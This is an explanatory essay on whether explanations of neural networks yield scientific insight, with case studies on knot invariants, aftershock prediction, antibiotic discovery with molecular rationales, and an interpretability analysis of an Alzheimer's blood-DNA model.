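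Oh and Jin therefore distinguish between claiming that nature *actually* works as an explanation describes and claiming only that it *possibly* does. Reliability and faithfulness alone never justify the first claim, and even the second needs outside support, such as an established theory, similar findings in systems that scientists already understand, or the prospect of a test on the phenomenon itself. Without such support, nobody can tell a serious hypothesis from an accident of the data, like the side markers on the X-rays.

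The solar system study had strong outside support because physicists had accepted Newton's law for centuries. Someone using the method on an unknown force would have less, but could argue that the network must resemble nature because its builders gave it nature's structure, with pairs of bodies, forces that add up and Newton's second law. Oh and Jin answer that this structure is an assumption about the world that people built into the model, not a discovery made by explaining it. The network can still work in its own way in the details that the assumptions leave open.

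This is right about the second and third laws, but it understates what Lemos and colleagues found, because they did not build in the inverse-square law. If forces act between pairs and obey Newton's laws of motion, the orbits reveal a lot about how force depends on distance, and Lemos and colleagues used the network and PySR to recover that dependence from the data. The result is as trustworthy as the assumptions, which physicists have tested in many other ways. Oh and Jin can accept this, since the support still comes from outside the chain. But that support was general knowledge of mechanics, which scientists may well have before they know the law they are looking for.

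The transformer of Vafa and colleagues predicted positions reliably, but the formulas distilled from it don't describe one consistent way of computing forces. A scientist who had never heard of Newton could have noticed this, because the formulas from the five samples disagreed. But she could not have run the test, which requires true values of the force. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only check a network against a theory that somebody has already proposed.

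An astronomer could choose between the ellipse-fitting transformer and the force-based one by testing both on a planet that something has knocked off course. A network that fits one curve through all the planet's positions should go wrong, because the planet has left its old ellipse, while one that uses only the latest positions should soon recover. The reasoning is the same as in Hacking's needle example, where microscope images became believable because biologists could interfere with the cell. It also suggests a limit to Oh and Jin's argument about perfect models. They count facts about what would happen under different conditions as part of a phenomenon's structure, but we could learn such facts from a model that gave the right answer for every possible disturbance, however it worked inside. Their argument is more convincing for claims about the mechanism that connects the disturbance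 to the result.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic about opaque models. As Oh and Jin describe her view, a neural network can give us understanding the way a highly idealised scientific model does. Physicists learn from models with frictionless surfaces although no such surface exists. Similarly, a network's internal workings don't have to resemble the phenomenon, as long as scientists have suitable evidence linking the network to the phenomenon and a justified way of translating facts about the network into claims about the world. They can then use the network to explain how the phenomenon could work.

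On this view, the transformer is useful even without a law of gravity, because its success shows that a planet's past positions contain nearly everything needed to predict the next one, at least in the simulations. An astronomer who didn't know this would have learned where to look for a law. Oh and Jin agree that models can suggest possibilities. They differ from Sullivan mostly in stressing that the network doesn't supply the linking evidence, while she stresses how much scientists can learn once they have it.

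### Is a short equation enough?

Cranmer's proposal assumes that scientists will be able to make sense of a formula once they have it, which is doubtful in many cases. For instance, PySR counts sin(sin x) and x + 2 as equally long, though only x + 2 is likely to mean anything to a physicist.

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who search for equations confuse brevity with interpretability. All 16 works they list from the field treat short equations as interpretable, and only two also examine whether anyone understands the mechanism behind the equation.

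Their main example is a beam fixed at one end with a weight pulling on the other. Suppose symbolic regression finds that the end moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where F is the force and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. An engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way. She will also see that the formula can't be right for large forces, because beyond F = λ₁/2λ₂ it predicts that pulling harder bends the beam less. Now suppose that F is the number of hours a student spends on revision and u is the exam result. The formula is just as short, but nobody can say what the two terms stand for, or whether the downturn is a mistake.

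The engineer understood the formula because she already knew about beams, and for the same reason she learned little from it. Rowan and Doostan conclude that scientists interpret an equation by connecting it to principles they already accept. They therefore question whether a machine can make a discovery that is both new and interpretable. They point out that scientists knew the short equations for ideal gases for decades before anyone could explain them through the motion of molecules.

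They are right that a short formula can be as isolated from the rest of science as a neural network. But their standard would count against new fundamental laws, which have no deeper principle to connect to. Newton had no mechanism for gravity. His law became a principle because it was short enough to calculate with, so people could use it to derive Kepler's ellipses, the tides and much else. A short formula may therefore be worth having before anyone can interpret it, as long as somebody goes on to find out what else it explains.

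The method has produced at least one new formula that scientists could treat in this way. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the 2020 study by Cranmer and colleagues found an equation that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby cosmic structures. This equation is a better test of the proposal than Newton's law because nobody knew it in advance. But the researchers got it from a detailed simulation of dark matter. To show that it also holds in the real universe, astronomers would have to compare it with measurements of real dark matter or derive it from physics they already trust.

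## Knots and aftershocks: clues checked without the network

The equation for dark matter still has to be tested on the real universe, whereas a proof can settle a mathematical claim for every case. In 2021 a team from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney used a neural network to look for a connection between two kinds of measurement on knots. They then proved that the connection exists, so in Duede's terms they used the network only for discovery. In a 2018 study of earthquakes, researchers also claimed a scientific insight from a network, but critics found that a far simpler model predicted aftershocks just as well.

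### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could pull one into the shape of the other without cutting it. To tell knots apart, mathematicians use invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is pulled.

Some invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, which is a whole number. To calculate it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a wire loop, and record in a table how curves on the surface wind around each other. Standard algebra turns the table into a list of numbers. The signature is the number of positive entries in the list minus the number of negative ones, plus a correction for how the surface twists along its edge.

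Other invariants are geometric and describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one *hyperbolic* geometry, a curved geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Because there is only one, the space's volume in that geometry is an invariant of the knot.

Three more geometric invariants come from thickening the knot into a tube until the tube touches itself. In the hyperbolic geometry, one can cut the tube's surface open and lay it flat as a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and has length λ, the *longitudinal translation*. The other, μ, runs once around the tube and is called the *meridional translation*. If the first side is horizontal, the second extends across by a and up by b, written as the complex number μ = a + bi. The three invariants λ, a and b fix the parallelogram's shape.

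The signature and the hyperbolic geometry belong to different branches of mathematics, and nobody knew of a connection between them. Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for one in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021).

### From a prediction to a theorem

They calculated invariants for about 2.7 million knots. They included all knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones drawn with 80 crossings. They then trained a network with three inner layers of 300 neurons to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It was never off by more than 2, and signatures are always even, so every wrong answer was the even number just above or below the correct one.

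This accuracy suggested that a connection existed but didn't show what it was. To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers gave each input i the score

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the loss and xᵢ is the value of the input. An input gets a high score if small changes in it make a large difference to how wrong the network is. Unlike the heatmaps for X-rays, these scores describe the whole dataset and not a single case. Three inputs stood out, and they were λ, a and b. The researchers checked this by training a new network on those three alone, and it did as well as the original.

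The mathematicians then had to work out how the three numbers fit together. They combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa/(a² + b²)

Re stands for the real part of a complex number. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle; in a rectangle, a and the slope are both 0. If you start on a line that circles the tube and walk along the tube at right angles to that line until you meet it again, the slope is how many turns you have drifted around the tube compared with the longitude.

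When the researchers plotted the signature σ against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with each knot's slope about twice its signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the proof, gives some examples. The knot 12a52 has λ = 27.72, a = −1.284 and b = 0.515, so its slope is about −18.6, while twice its signature of −8 is −16. The stevedore knot has a slope of 1.8 and a signature of 0. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78 percent accuracy, so the slope captured what the network had found.

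The researchers first conjectured that the gap between the two quantities is never much larger than the volume. In symbols, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The researchers generated about 36,000 more knots from repeated braid patterns, chosen to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples. The proof paper explains how it can fail when three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together q full times. For large q, the slope is roughly −9q and twice the signature is roughly −8q, so the gap between them grows roughly in proportion to q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Twisting two groups of strands in opposite directions can even give a knot whose slope and signature have opposite signs.

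Random knots rarely contain so many twists in one place, so the problem did not show up in the network's accuracy or in the millions of examples. The X-ray networks had the same weakness at new hospitals, but here the researchers could build the unusual cases themselves.

Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. The *injectivity radius*, inj(K), detects such loops. It is the largest radius at which a ball centred anywhere outside the tube still doesn't overlap itself. This quantity also had a fairly high attribution score, and it repaired the conjecture. The theorem that the mathematicians proved is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

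|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

The largest c needed in their examples was 0.234, and they suspect 0.3 is always enough. In a second theorem, they replaced the injectivity radius with a correction for each short loop that winds around the knot an odd number of times.

The proof also shows why the slope and signature are connected. Davies, Juhász and colleagues divided the space outside the tube into tetrahedra and used them to build a surface with the knot as its edge. They made the surface twist n times along the knot, where n is the even number closest to the slope. By a 1978 theorem of Gordon and Litherland, the signature is then n/2 plus a contribution from the surface's table of numbers. The number of tetrahedra limits the size of the table, which in turn limits the contribution.

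The proof paper also applies its theorem to Dehn surgery, in which mathematicians remove a tube around a knot and glue it back differently to make a new space. They label each way of doing this with a fraction. Most of the resulting spaces are hyperbolic, and the theorem implies that the fractions for the exceptions lie in a limited range around −2σ. For a well-known knot with signature −8, the exceptions lie between 16 and 20. The theorem also gives a new way to use hyperbolic geometry to estimate how complicated a surface in four dimensions must be if the knot is its edge. The mathematicians conjecture that the relationship is much tighter for random knots, with the gap growing only with the square root of the volume.

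### Did it take a neural network?

DeepMind (2021) credits attribution with guiding Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks this overstates what the network did. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he breaks the work into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two, which showed that the signature is predictable and narrowed the inputs to three. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis also argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were only about a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples. He didn't test this, though the team has published the code needed to try.

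The proof paper partly supports him. It describes early scatter plots of the signature against several geometric invariants, in which the strongest and most surprising correlation was with a, the real part of the meridional translation. It also credits machine learning with revealing that relationship, so it isn't clear how much the mathematicians would have learned from the plots alone. But anyone who had plotted the signature against a with good data would have had the most important part of the clue.

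A simple table of correlations might not have shown the rest. The length λ is always positive, so it can't by itself indicate whether a signature is positive or negative, and it matters only in combination with a. KnotInfo, a public table of knots, omits the sign of a for knots with up to 12 crossings, which would have hidden much of the pattern. The software that Davies and colleagues used calculates the sign. A statistician with their dataset could probably have found the slope, but nobody had assembled such a dataset and looked for the relationship.

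Davis accepts that the network did more in the project's other result, which concerns symmetric groups, the sets of all ways to reorder a number of objects. Each pair of reorderings has a graph and a polynomial, and mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs had 362,880 points, too many for anyone to inspect. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients well from the graphs, and attribution showed that it relied unusually often on edges that represent swaps with the first or last object. Those edges weren't labeled in the graphs, and the mathematicians hadn't expected them to be important.

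This led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved that the polynomial can be computed from a suitable split. A proof that every split of this kind works would settle the old conjecture. They don't have one, but the splits worked in all of the roughly three million cases they checked in the smaller groups. A plot or a table of correlations could hardly have replaced the network here.

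### Where aftershocks strike

Seismologists can predict fairly well how quickly the aftershocks of a large earthquake will die away, but predicting where they will occur is harder. A common approach uses the *Coulomb failure stress change*, which estimates whether the main earthquake pushed nearby faults closer to slipping. It combines the change in the force along a fault with the change in the force that presses its two sides together.

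DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a network to do better. They used 199 models of how faults had slipped in 118 large earthquakes and divided the ground around each fault into cells 5 kilometres across. For each cell, they calculated six numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there. The network's twelve inputs were the absolute values of these numbers and the same values with a minus sign. It had six inner layers of 50 neurons each and 13,451 adjustable values. It predicted whether the cell would have at least one aftershock within a year. The researchers trained it on about three quarters of the earthquakes and tested it on the rest.

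The network ranked cells much better than the Coulomb measure did, with an AUROC of 0.849 compared with 0.583. But neither method was good at predicting which individual cells would have aftershocks. Only about 6 percent of the cells the network labelled as having aftershocks had any, compared with 3 percent for the Coulomb measure.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it an idealised earthquake, with one metre of slip along a straight fault 60 kilometres long, and compared its predictions with 40 simpler measures. Three measures each explained more than 98 percent of the variation in the predictions:

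- the maximum change in shear stress, the kind of stress that makes rock slide past rock
- the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to predict when metal will bend permanently
- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress changes

DeVries and colleagues concluded that these quantities may control how earthquakes trigger aftershocks. The third quantity is an odd candidate for a physical cause, because its value depends on the orientation of the coordinate axes.

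### One neuron instead of hundreds

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single neuron. For a stress measure x, the predicted probability of an aftershock is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x))

where β₀ and β₁ are the only adjustable values. With any of the three measures above as x, the AUROC was 0.85.

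Even these two values contribute little to the score, because AUROC measures only ranking and the formula ranks the cells in the same order as x. DeVries and colleagues had reported that the shear stress measure alone scored 0.847. According to Mignan and Broccardo, a 2017 study by DeVries's group had already found AUROCs of about 0.85 for the same simple measures.

They then dropped stress altogether and used only the distance r from the cell to the fault and the average slip d, both in metres:

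P = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

If the fault slipped by 1 metre, P falls to one half about 24 kilometres away. If it slipped by 4 metres, that distance doubles. These probabilities are far too high to take literally, because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. At the cutoff of one half, only 5.4 percent of the selected cells had any. But the ranking is at least as good as the network's:

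| Method | Values set by training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | none | 0.583 |
| Maximum change in shear stress | none | 0.847 |
| Deep network, 12 stress inputs | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| One neuron, one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron, distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

In Mignan (2019), *Forecasting aftershocks*, one of the critics explains why he was suspicious. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become steadily rarer with distance from a fault, so a pattern that only a deep network could find would have been surprising. Deep networks are most useful for data such as images, where the meaning depends on how thousands of pixels fit together. This network was never given a map of an earthquake, and made a separate prediction for each cell from twelve numbers.

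In October 2019, Nature published a version of the critique, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, alongside a reply by Brendan Meade, the senior author of the original study. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes him as saying that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". He has a point, since the original study reports the match and presents it as the insight. But this doesn't answer the objection that his group had published the good performance of the simple measures a year earlier.

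### The dispute over leakage

In *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), the data scientist Rajiv Shah made a different criticism, arguing that the study had data leakage. This occurs when information about the test cases gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. His main evidence was that the network scored higher on the test earthquakes than on those it was trained on, whereas models usually do slightly worse on new data. In the code he published with his analysis, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, he also got similar results after training on 1,500 cells instead of 4.7 million. He suggested there that the way the researchers split the data might have caused the leakage.

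Nature decided against a correction. According to Shah, the journal told him that the researchers were mainly interested in insight into nature, not in the details of the algorithm. In a letter to the journal quoted by Synced, DeVries and Meade similarly wrote that they were earthquake scientists who wanted some insight into aftershock patterns, and that they had "accomplished this goal".

This is a poor defence, because an insight drawn from a network's predictions depends on those predictions being good. But leakage probably didn't produce the high score. DeVries and colleagues kept different models of the same earthquake together, in either the training set or the test set. Two large earthquakes in one region could still share aftershocks, so this doesn't rule leakage out. However, the shear stress measure scored within 0.002 of the network, and leakage can't have helped it because it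 involves no training. The high test score may also have been luck, because some earthquakes are much easier than others. The network's AUROC was 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake and 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake.

### Testing an insight with a simpler model

In both studies, a single quantity did as well as the network. For the knots, this meant that the mathematicians had understood what the network was using, and the quantity was new. The aftershock researchers had also correctly found simple measures that reproduced their network's predictions, but those measures were already available. Matching a network with a simple model shows how much of the network's performance a claimed insight explains, and doesn't refute the insight. One still has to ask whether anybody already knew the simple model.

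The comparison should also include simple models based on rival explanations. Distance and slip predict aftershocks as well as stress does, so the network's resemblance to a stress measure is little evidence that this kind of stress triggers aftershocks. These stress measures are all large near the fault and small far away, and the network may have been using them as a substitute for distance. DeVries and colleagues included distance among the 40 measures they compared with their network, but their conclusions were about stress.

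The Coulomb measure's poor score doesn't settle the question either, because the comparison may depend heavily on the assumptions behind the stress calculation. Mignan suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the measure might score about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the main earthquake had released all the existing stress in the region, since the predicted danger zone would then surround the fault.

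Seismologists can't settle their question with a proof, as the mathematicians could, so they need data from more earthquakes. The aftershock catalogue that DeVries and colleagues used ended in November 2012, so later earthquakes could provide an independent check. To separate the effect of stress from that of distance, researchers could compare cells equally far from the same fault but with different changes in shear stress. If the cells with larger changes had more aftershocks, stress would explain something that distance doesn't.

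## Antibiotics: from a network's reasons to tests in mice

A chemist can often check a network's prediction about a molecule by buying the molecule and testing it on bacteria. Wong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They trained networks to recognise molecules that stop bacteria from growing, worked out which part of each promising molecule the networks' prediction depended on, and used these parts to decide which molecules to study. One of the molecules later worked against infection in mice.

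The researchers wanted a new structural class, meaning a family of antibiotics built around a core that existing antibiotics don't have. Bacteria that resist one antibiotic in a family often resist the others too, so a new family is more useful than another antibiotic from an old one.

### From 39,312 compounds to 12 million

To get training data, the researchers tested 39,312 compounds on cultures of *Staphylococcus aureus* and recorded which ones stopped its growth. This bacterium causes abscesses and sepsis, and its drug-resistant form, MRSA, is hard to treat. Because a compound that kills bacteria is no use as a drug if it also kills the patient's cells, they tested the same compounds on human liver cancer cells, muscle cells and lung cells.

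They then trained graph networks, the kind that learned about gravity from the solar system. These networks pass messages between bonded atoms instead of planets and combine the results into one score for the molecule. Some predicted antibacterial activity, and others predicted toxicity to human cells.

The researchers used these networks to score 12,076,365 compounds. They kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, new structures and chemical properties that suit a medicine. Wong and Collins (2023) report in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, a summary for Nature, that 3,646 compounds remained, or about three in every ten thousand.

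Requiring new structures makes the networks' task harder. Older computational methods often fail on molecules unlike those they were built from, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, although these are the molecules medicine most needs. Graph networks may do better, but they have the same basic problem. Anyone who filters for both high scores and unfamiliar structures is deliberately using a network under distribution shift, so a high score is only a reason to test the compound.

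### Finding the piece behind the score

Wong and colleagues looked for what they call a rationale, a small piece of a molecule that accounts for much of its score. The idea comes from Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures*. In their version, a rationale has to meet three conditions:

- It has at most about 20 atoms.
- All its atoms are connected.
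- The model still gives it a score above a chosen threshold when it is on its own.

To find one, a program starts with the whole molecule and deletes parts from the outside, one bond or ring at a time. Suppose a molecule scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50. Deleting a small group at the edge lowers the score to 0.88, and deleting a ring at one end then lowers it to 0.81. If deleting a chlorine atom next would lower it to 0.22, the program should keep the chlorine and try deleting something else.

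The number of possible pieces grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so the program can't try them all. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use to choose moves. Here, each move is a deletion. At each step, the program picks the deletion *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · R(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

N(a) is the number of times the program has tried this deletion at this point, and ΣN is the total for all the deletions available there. Q(a) is the average score of the small pieces those tries ended with, R(a) is the score immediately after the deletion, and c sets how much the program explores.

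Suppose c is 1 and there are two possible deletions, A and B. The program has tried A three times, with an average final score of 0.5, and the score just after A is 0.6. A's value is 0.5 + 0.6 × √3 / 4, or about 0.76. The program has never tried B, so B's Q is 0, but the score just after B is 0.5. B's value is 0 + 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, so the program tries B next. As the tries add up, the second term shrinks and the program increasingly chooses deletions that have led to good rationales.

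This search finds small pieces with high scores, but it doesn't prove that no smaller piece would also score high. A rationale is also sufficient for a high score but not always necessary. If a molecule contains two copies of an active piece, either might keep the score high on its own, and the program could return one of them even though deleting it from the whole molecule would hardly change the score. An isolated piece may also be unlike anything in the training data, so its score may be less reliable than the whole molecule's.

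A rationale is still easier to use than a heatmap. A chemist can search a catalogue for other molecules that contain it or make new ones around it. Jin and colleagues developed rationales for designing new molecules. They merged pieces responsible for different properties and had a network complete them into whole molecules. On a task with three requirements, their success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method. But other models judged whether the molecules met the requirements, so this result doesn't show how the molecules would behave in a test tube.

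### Tests on bacteria and mice

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds on *S. aureus* in the laboratory. They found a higher hit rate, the share of tested compounds that work, in the structural classes they had derived from rationales. Wong and Collins describe the improvement as substantial.

Only nine of the 283 tested compounds came from the five promising classes, not about 280 as MDedge reported. The hit rate for compounds with a shared rationale was therefore calculated from just nine molecules, and the other 274 were the comparison group.

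The researchers concentrated on one rationale, which two compounds shared. Both worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and the bacteria did not develop much resistance to them. The class was also active against enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin. In mice infected with MRSA, compound 1 reduced the number of bacteria in infected skin and in a thigh infection, which is difficult to treat.

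The mouse experiments are a more independent check than the tests on bacteria. A test in a dish measures the same thing as the training data, but for a new molecule. In an animal, a compound also has to reach the infection and survive the body's chemistry, neither of which the training data covered.

Further experiments suggested that the compounds work by disrupting the difference in acidity and charge that bacteria maintain across their cell membrane and use to produce energy. The compounds do little damage to human cell membranes. The rationale identified which part of the molecule might matter, but it could not have revealed how the compounds work, because the networks received only chemical structures and growth measurements.

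### What did the explanations add to the scores?

Compounds 1 and 2 already had high scores before the researchers computed their rationales, since they looked for rationales only among compounds that had passed the filters. A laboratory that could test every compound left after filtering would therefore have found both without rationales. But the rationales could help the researchers choose among thousands of candidates.

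In an earlier study from Collins's laboratory, described in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,335 molecules tested against the bacterium *E. coli* and used it to score more than 107 million others. They chose candidates by score, structure and availability, without using explanations of the scores. They found halicin, which cured infections in mice and works differently from conventional antibiotics, and eight other antibacterial compounds structurally distant from known antibiotics. So explanations aren't necessary for finding antibiotics with new structures, and halicin even seems to attack bacteria in much the same way as compound 1.

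To measure an explanation's value, one therefore has to compare it with ranking by score. The antibiotic researcher Lynn Silver, whose opinion Nature printed beside the summary, thought the system might well improve the odds of finding new classes compared with random screening. That is a fair judgment of the system as a whole, but most of the improvement could come from the scores rather than the explanations.

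The hit rates in the 2023 study come closer to the right comparison, but nine compounds are too few for a precise answer. If three of the nine worked, for example, the hit rate would be 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 70 percent. The nine compounds also weren't independent tests of the method, because compounds that share a core tend to succeed or fail together.

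Even in a larger sample, compounds with rationales might have a higher hit rate just because their overall scores are higher. A compound gets a rationale only if some small piece of it scores highly, and a compound with such a piece may also score higher as a whole. A fair test would pair compounds with nearly equal scores, one with a shared rationale and one without. It would need about 80 compounds in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 20 and 40 percent.

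Rationales would also need to be compared with a simpler method. Standard chemistry software can find the largest structure that a set of molecules has in common, so a chemist could sort the top-scoring compounds into families without examining what the network responded to. Molecules can share parts that have nothing to do with their activity, like the repeated sequences in the DNA study by Avsec and colleagues, so rationales might do better, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

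A high hit rate would show that rationales are useful for choosing compounds, but not that they are correct. Suppose every active compound in the training data contains both piece A and piece B, because the chemists who made them always started from the same ingredient. If only A kills bacteria, a network could still learn to predict activity from B. New compounds containing B might often work because they contain A as well. To find out which piece matters, chemists would have to make and test molecules with one piece but not the other, much as the geneticists broke one motif at a time. Without such a test, a rationale, like any explanation of a model, is only a hypothesis about nature.

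The study gives good evidence that its procedure can find a promising antibiotic, but weaker evidence that the explanations helped. The review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* goes too far when it treats the results as proof that models in drug discovery can be interpretable. The drug worked in mice, but it could have done so even if the network had scored it highly for the wrong reason.

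### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers also search for rationales. *AdaptMol* (2025), a model for drug projects that have only a few labelled molecules, uses nearly the same tree search and the same limit of 20 atoms. It also accepts a piece of a molecule as a rationale if the model's own score for it is high enough. With so few labelled molecules, a piece is more likely to predict activity by accident, so laboratory tests of the rationales are more important. The review of deep learning also describes MFAGCN, a graph network that combines a molecule's structure with three standard lists of its chemical features and helps to identify the groups of atoms that affect antibacterial activity.

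Much recent work has gone into designing molecules instead of choosing them from a catalogue. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which an MIT team used generative AI to design new antibiotics. Two, NG1 for drug-resistant gonorrhoea and DN1 for MRSA, worked in animals. Neither is an approved medicine. Their success is evidence for computer-aided design, but not for explanations of what a network has learned.

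As of October 2026, there seems to be no public report that compound 1 or 2 has entered a clinical trial. Phare Bio, a nonprofit that develops antibiotics with Collins's laboratory, announced in June 2025 that the partners had discovered three new classes and were moving candidates "toward preclinical development", the stage before trials in people, but it did not name the candidates. The slow progress isn't a sign that the class has failed, because one researcher told Scientific American that discovering a new antibiotic traditionally takes around 12 years, and that finding a candidate for clinical trials takes three to six.

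Wong and Collins listed some remaining work, such as testing whether the compounds still kill bacteria in the presence of blood serum proteins. In December, Phare Bio (2025) announced that it would develop an antibiotic with the drug company Basilea, which has committed to taking a viable candidate through clinical development. The antibiotic is meant for Gram-negative bacteria, which have thin cell walls and an extra outer membrane. The class that Wong and colleagues found works against Gram-positive bacteria such as *S. aureus*, so the partners are probably developing something else.

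## Alzheimer's blood test: from learned features to a candidate biomarker

The antibiotic researchers could buy a molecule and see whether it killed bacteria. A claim about a disease in people takes longer to check because it needs samples from many patients. In January 2026 Goodfire, an AI company that sells interpretability tools, made such a claim in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Its researchers examined a neural network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. They concluded that the network relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments and used this idea to build a much simpler test. If they are right, fragment length is a new biomarker, or measurable sign, of Alzheimer's.

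### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it up. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews what determines the size of the pieces. The most common length is about 166 bases. Around 146 of these were wound around a nucleosome, which protected them from the enzymes, and the other 20 linked that nucleosome to the next. The lengths therefore carry information about how the cell packed its DNA and which enzymes cut it. Half of this cell-free DNA disappears within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample shows what happened recently.

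The fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that cells attach to some of the Cs in their DNA. Different types of cell tag different places, so the pattern can show what kind of cell a fragment came from. This is attractive for a brain disease because it could avoid the need to take a sample of the brain. But according to *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, blood plasma typically contains only around 10 nanograms of cell-free DNA per millilitre, and only a small part of that probably comes from the brain.

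### From fragments to a diagnosis

Goodfire examined Pleiades, a network from Prima Mente, a company that works on brain diseases. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion weights. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where a token is either one base or a mark for a methyl group. It learned first to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word, and then to reconstruct sequences. For each DNA fragment, its last layer produces a long list of numbers called an embedding.

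Pleiades doesn't diagnose anyone by itself. Prima Mente built a separate classifier on top of it, which works in four steps:

1. It keeps only fragments from regions of the genome whose methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.
2. It combines the embeddings of all the fragments from one region into a single embedding for that region.
3. It combines the regions into a single embedding for the person.
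4. It uses this last embedding to predict whether the person has Alzheimer's.

The company trained the classifier on more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. Doctors had diagnosed about half of the people with Alzheimer's, and those with and without the diagnosis were similar in age and sex. The company then tested the classifier on 25 people from another group, called OPTIMA. These people differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories had collected and sequenced the samples.

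Goodfire says the classifier is comparable to the leading protein tests. The trade magazine GEN reports an "89% success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein measurements, but doesn't define success.

### Probes for known signals

Goodfire's researchers first asked which properties of a fragment they could recover from its embedding. They used probes, which are very simple models that predict a known property from a network's internal activity. A probe for fragment length might have the form

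predicted length = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding. Researchers choose the weights and b using fragments of known length and then test the probe on other fragments. If it does well, the embedding contains the length in a form that another model could easily use.

The probes recovered both length and methylation accurately. They did less well on which part of the genome the fragment came from.

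A successful probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the property. The same problem arose with patients' sex in the X-ray networks. Probes also can't find properties that nobody has thought to test for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To see what the classifier was using, Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. This second network converts each embedding into a list of features, most of them inactive, and then approximately rebuilds the embedding from the list.

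The *encoder* calculates how active each feature is:

a = keepₖ(Wx + c)

Here x is the embedding, W and c are weights and biases set by training, and keepₖ leaves the k largest results alone and turns the rest into zeros. The *decoder* rebuilds the embedding by adding up the active features:

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + b

Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, a list of numbers as long as the embedding, and aᵢ is the amount of it to add. There are usually many more features than numbers in the embedding. The *loss* is the squared difference between the original and the copy:

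L = |x − x̂|²

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the embedding by these same directions, and the biases are 0. For the embedding (3, 4), the encoder gets 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Since k is 1, it keeps only the largest value, 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original embedding.

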